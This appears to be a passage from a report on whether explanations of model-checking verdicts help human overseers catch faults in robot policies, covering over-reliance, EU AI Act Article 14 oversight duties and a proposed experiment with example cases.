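One argument for explanations is that overseers have limited time. A policy can have hundreds of thousands of states, but a person can inspect perhaps a few dozen and, without guidance, will probably miss a rare fault. In the sepsis study with COOL-MC, for example, the survival probability was as high as possible, and only the importance scores showed that the policy relied heavily on the previous dose.

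Explanations can also expose an error in the model. Suppose the model gives "fast" a 5% chance of crashing on each attempt, but the true figure is 10%. Model checking then computes a crash probability of 0.09 for the policy under test, and the policy passes. An overseer who sees only the 0.09 can't check it until the robot has made many trips. A path list or sentence that includes the 5% lets the overseer check that figure against the test records.

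The opposing argument is that few overseers will make this comparison. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment tended to approve confidently, even though they earned money for finding errors. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study trusted a longer text more, even though its extra steps didn't matter. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may therefore do more harm than the number alone, because it gives the overseer a reason to stop checking.

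Several explanations of the same verdict can make this worse. If the model contains the wrong crash rate, the path list, the subsystem, the certificate and the decision tree will all reflect that error and agree with one another. An overseer could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation that the model describes the real corridor correctly.

The studies above provide little direct evidence about *over-reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Most tested correct explanations, even where the comparison versions were incomplete, so participants who believed everything they read would have done well. In their second study, Das and colleagues used a neural network that could name the wrong cause, but they did not analyse those cases separately.

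An explanation seems most likely to reduce over-reliance if it contains a claim that the overseer can easily check against information from outside the model. The crash rate of "fast" is such a claim, but a responsibility share of 0.06 is not, because no test drive can show that it is wrong. Checking must take less effort than repeating the analysis, or a busy overseer will skip it. These conditions follow from what the overseer has to do, and the experiments described here don't test them.

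### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
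- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available interpretation tools
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to EU product-safety law. Whether a delivery robot is high-risk depends on its function and on the product rules that apply to it.

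The explanations in the earlier sections could support the duties to understand the system and interpret its output. For instance, an operator can learn the robot's normal behaviour from a decision tree that shows when it drives fast. But most of these explanations describe a model before the robot is in use, while Article 14 also requires monitoring during use. They also don't provide a way to stop the robot. A shield can block an action automatically, but it doesn't replace a person who can intervene.

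The Act doesn't prescribe a type of explanation or a minimum test score. Using these methods is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy Article 14, which requires that operators be able to oversee the system. People liking an explanation is weak evidence that it helps them do so. Evidence that operators detect faults and intervene in time would be much stronger, but nobody has published it for explanations of model-checking verdicts.

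### An experiment that could decide the matter

Such evidence would have to come from an experiment in which the right decision varies and the verdict is sometimes wrong. The robot example provides five kinds of case:

| Case | Policy | Reported crash probability and limit | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty policy | "corridor", "fast" | 0.17, limit 0.1 | send it back and change one of the two decisions |
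| safe policy | "corridor", "slow" | 0.05, limit 0.1 | approve it |
| impossible limit | "corridor", "slow" | 0.05, limit 0.04 | change the robot or the building |
| incomplete requirement | "corridor", then "wait" forever | 0.01, limit 0.1 | reject it and add a requirement to deliver |
| wrong model | "corridor", "fast" | 0.09, limit 0.1 | reject the verdict and correct the model |

The experiment would need larger models, because anyone can work out the answers for the five-state robot. It should also include faults that no single decision causes. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a vehicle whose planner demands a sharp turn while its controller limits steering at low speed. When the vehicle drifts off the planned path towards an obstacle, a safety system brakes, which slows the vehicle and restricts the steering further, so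 it can get stuck in the middle of a junction. Each component is simple and sensible on its own, so a good explanation should help people find the combination that causes the fault.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also stress that a formal guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system, so the wrong-model case is essential. All participants would receive the same test records. In the wrong-model case, the records would include 40 crashes in 400 "fast" attempts, twice as many as the model predicts. In the other cases, they would match the model, apart from normal variation. Some wrong models should also be too pessimistic, so that participants can't succeed just by rejecting every verdict that conflicts with the records.

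One group would receive only the verdict. Other groups would each receive the verdict with one form of explanation, such as a path list, a subsystem, importance scores, responsibility shares, the nearest passing policy, a decision tree or sentences. The certificate group would be told that an independent program had accepted the certificate. Another group would receive true but irrelevant text of the same length, such as a description of the robot's hardware. If this group became as confident as the others, the added confidence would come from having something to read.

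Everyone would have the same amount of time and would do four things:

1. approve the policy, send it back, question the requirement or question the model, and state how confident they are
2. mark the decision or model entry that should change
3. predict the policy's action in several states, including rare ones that the explanation doesn't mention
4. watch simulated runs and stop the system when they think it necessary

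The participants should include safety engineers and operators as well as people recruited online, since training affects how well people read formal material. Groups of 13 to 15 would be too small. If each person judges one case, each group needs about 150 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. The groups could be smaller if each person judged several cases, but they would need to be larger if the study compared many forms of explanation with the verdict alone.

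The researchers should state in advance which results would count for and against each form of explanation. A form would count as helpful for repair if people located more faults in the same time. To count as helpful for approval, it would also have to help people distinguish policies that deserve approval from those that don't, without leading them to approve more policies based on a wrong model. Subsystems, for example, might help developers find faults but also make assessors more willing to accept a false verdict. In that case, it would be sensible to give subsystems to developers, and to give assessors the verdict with the test records and the few model entries they can check against those records.
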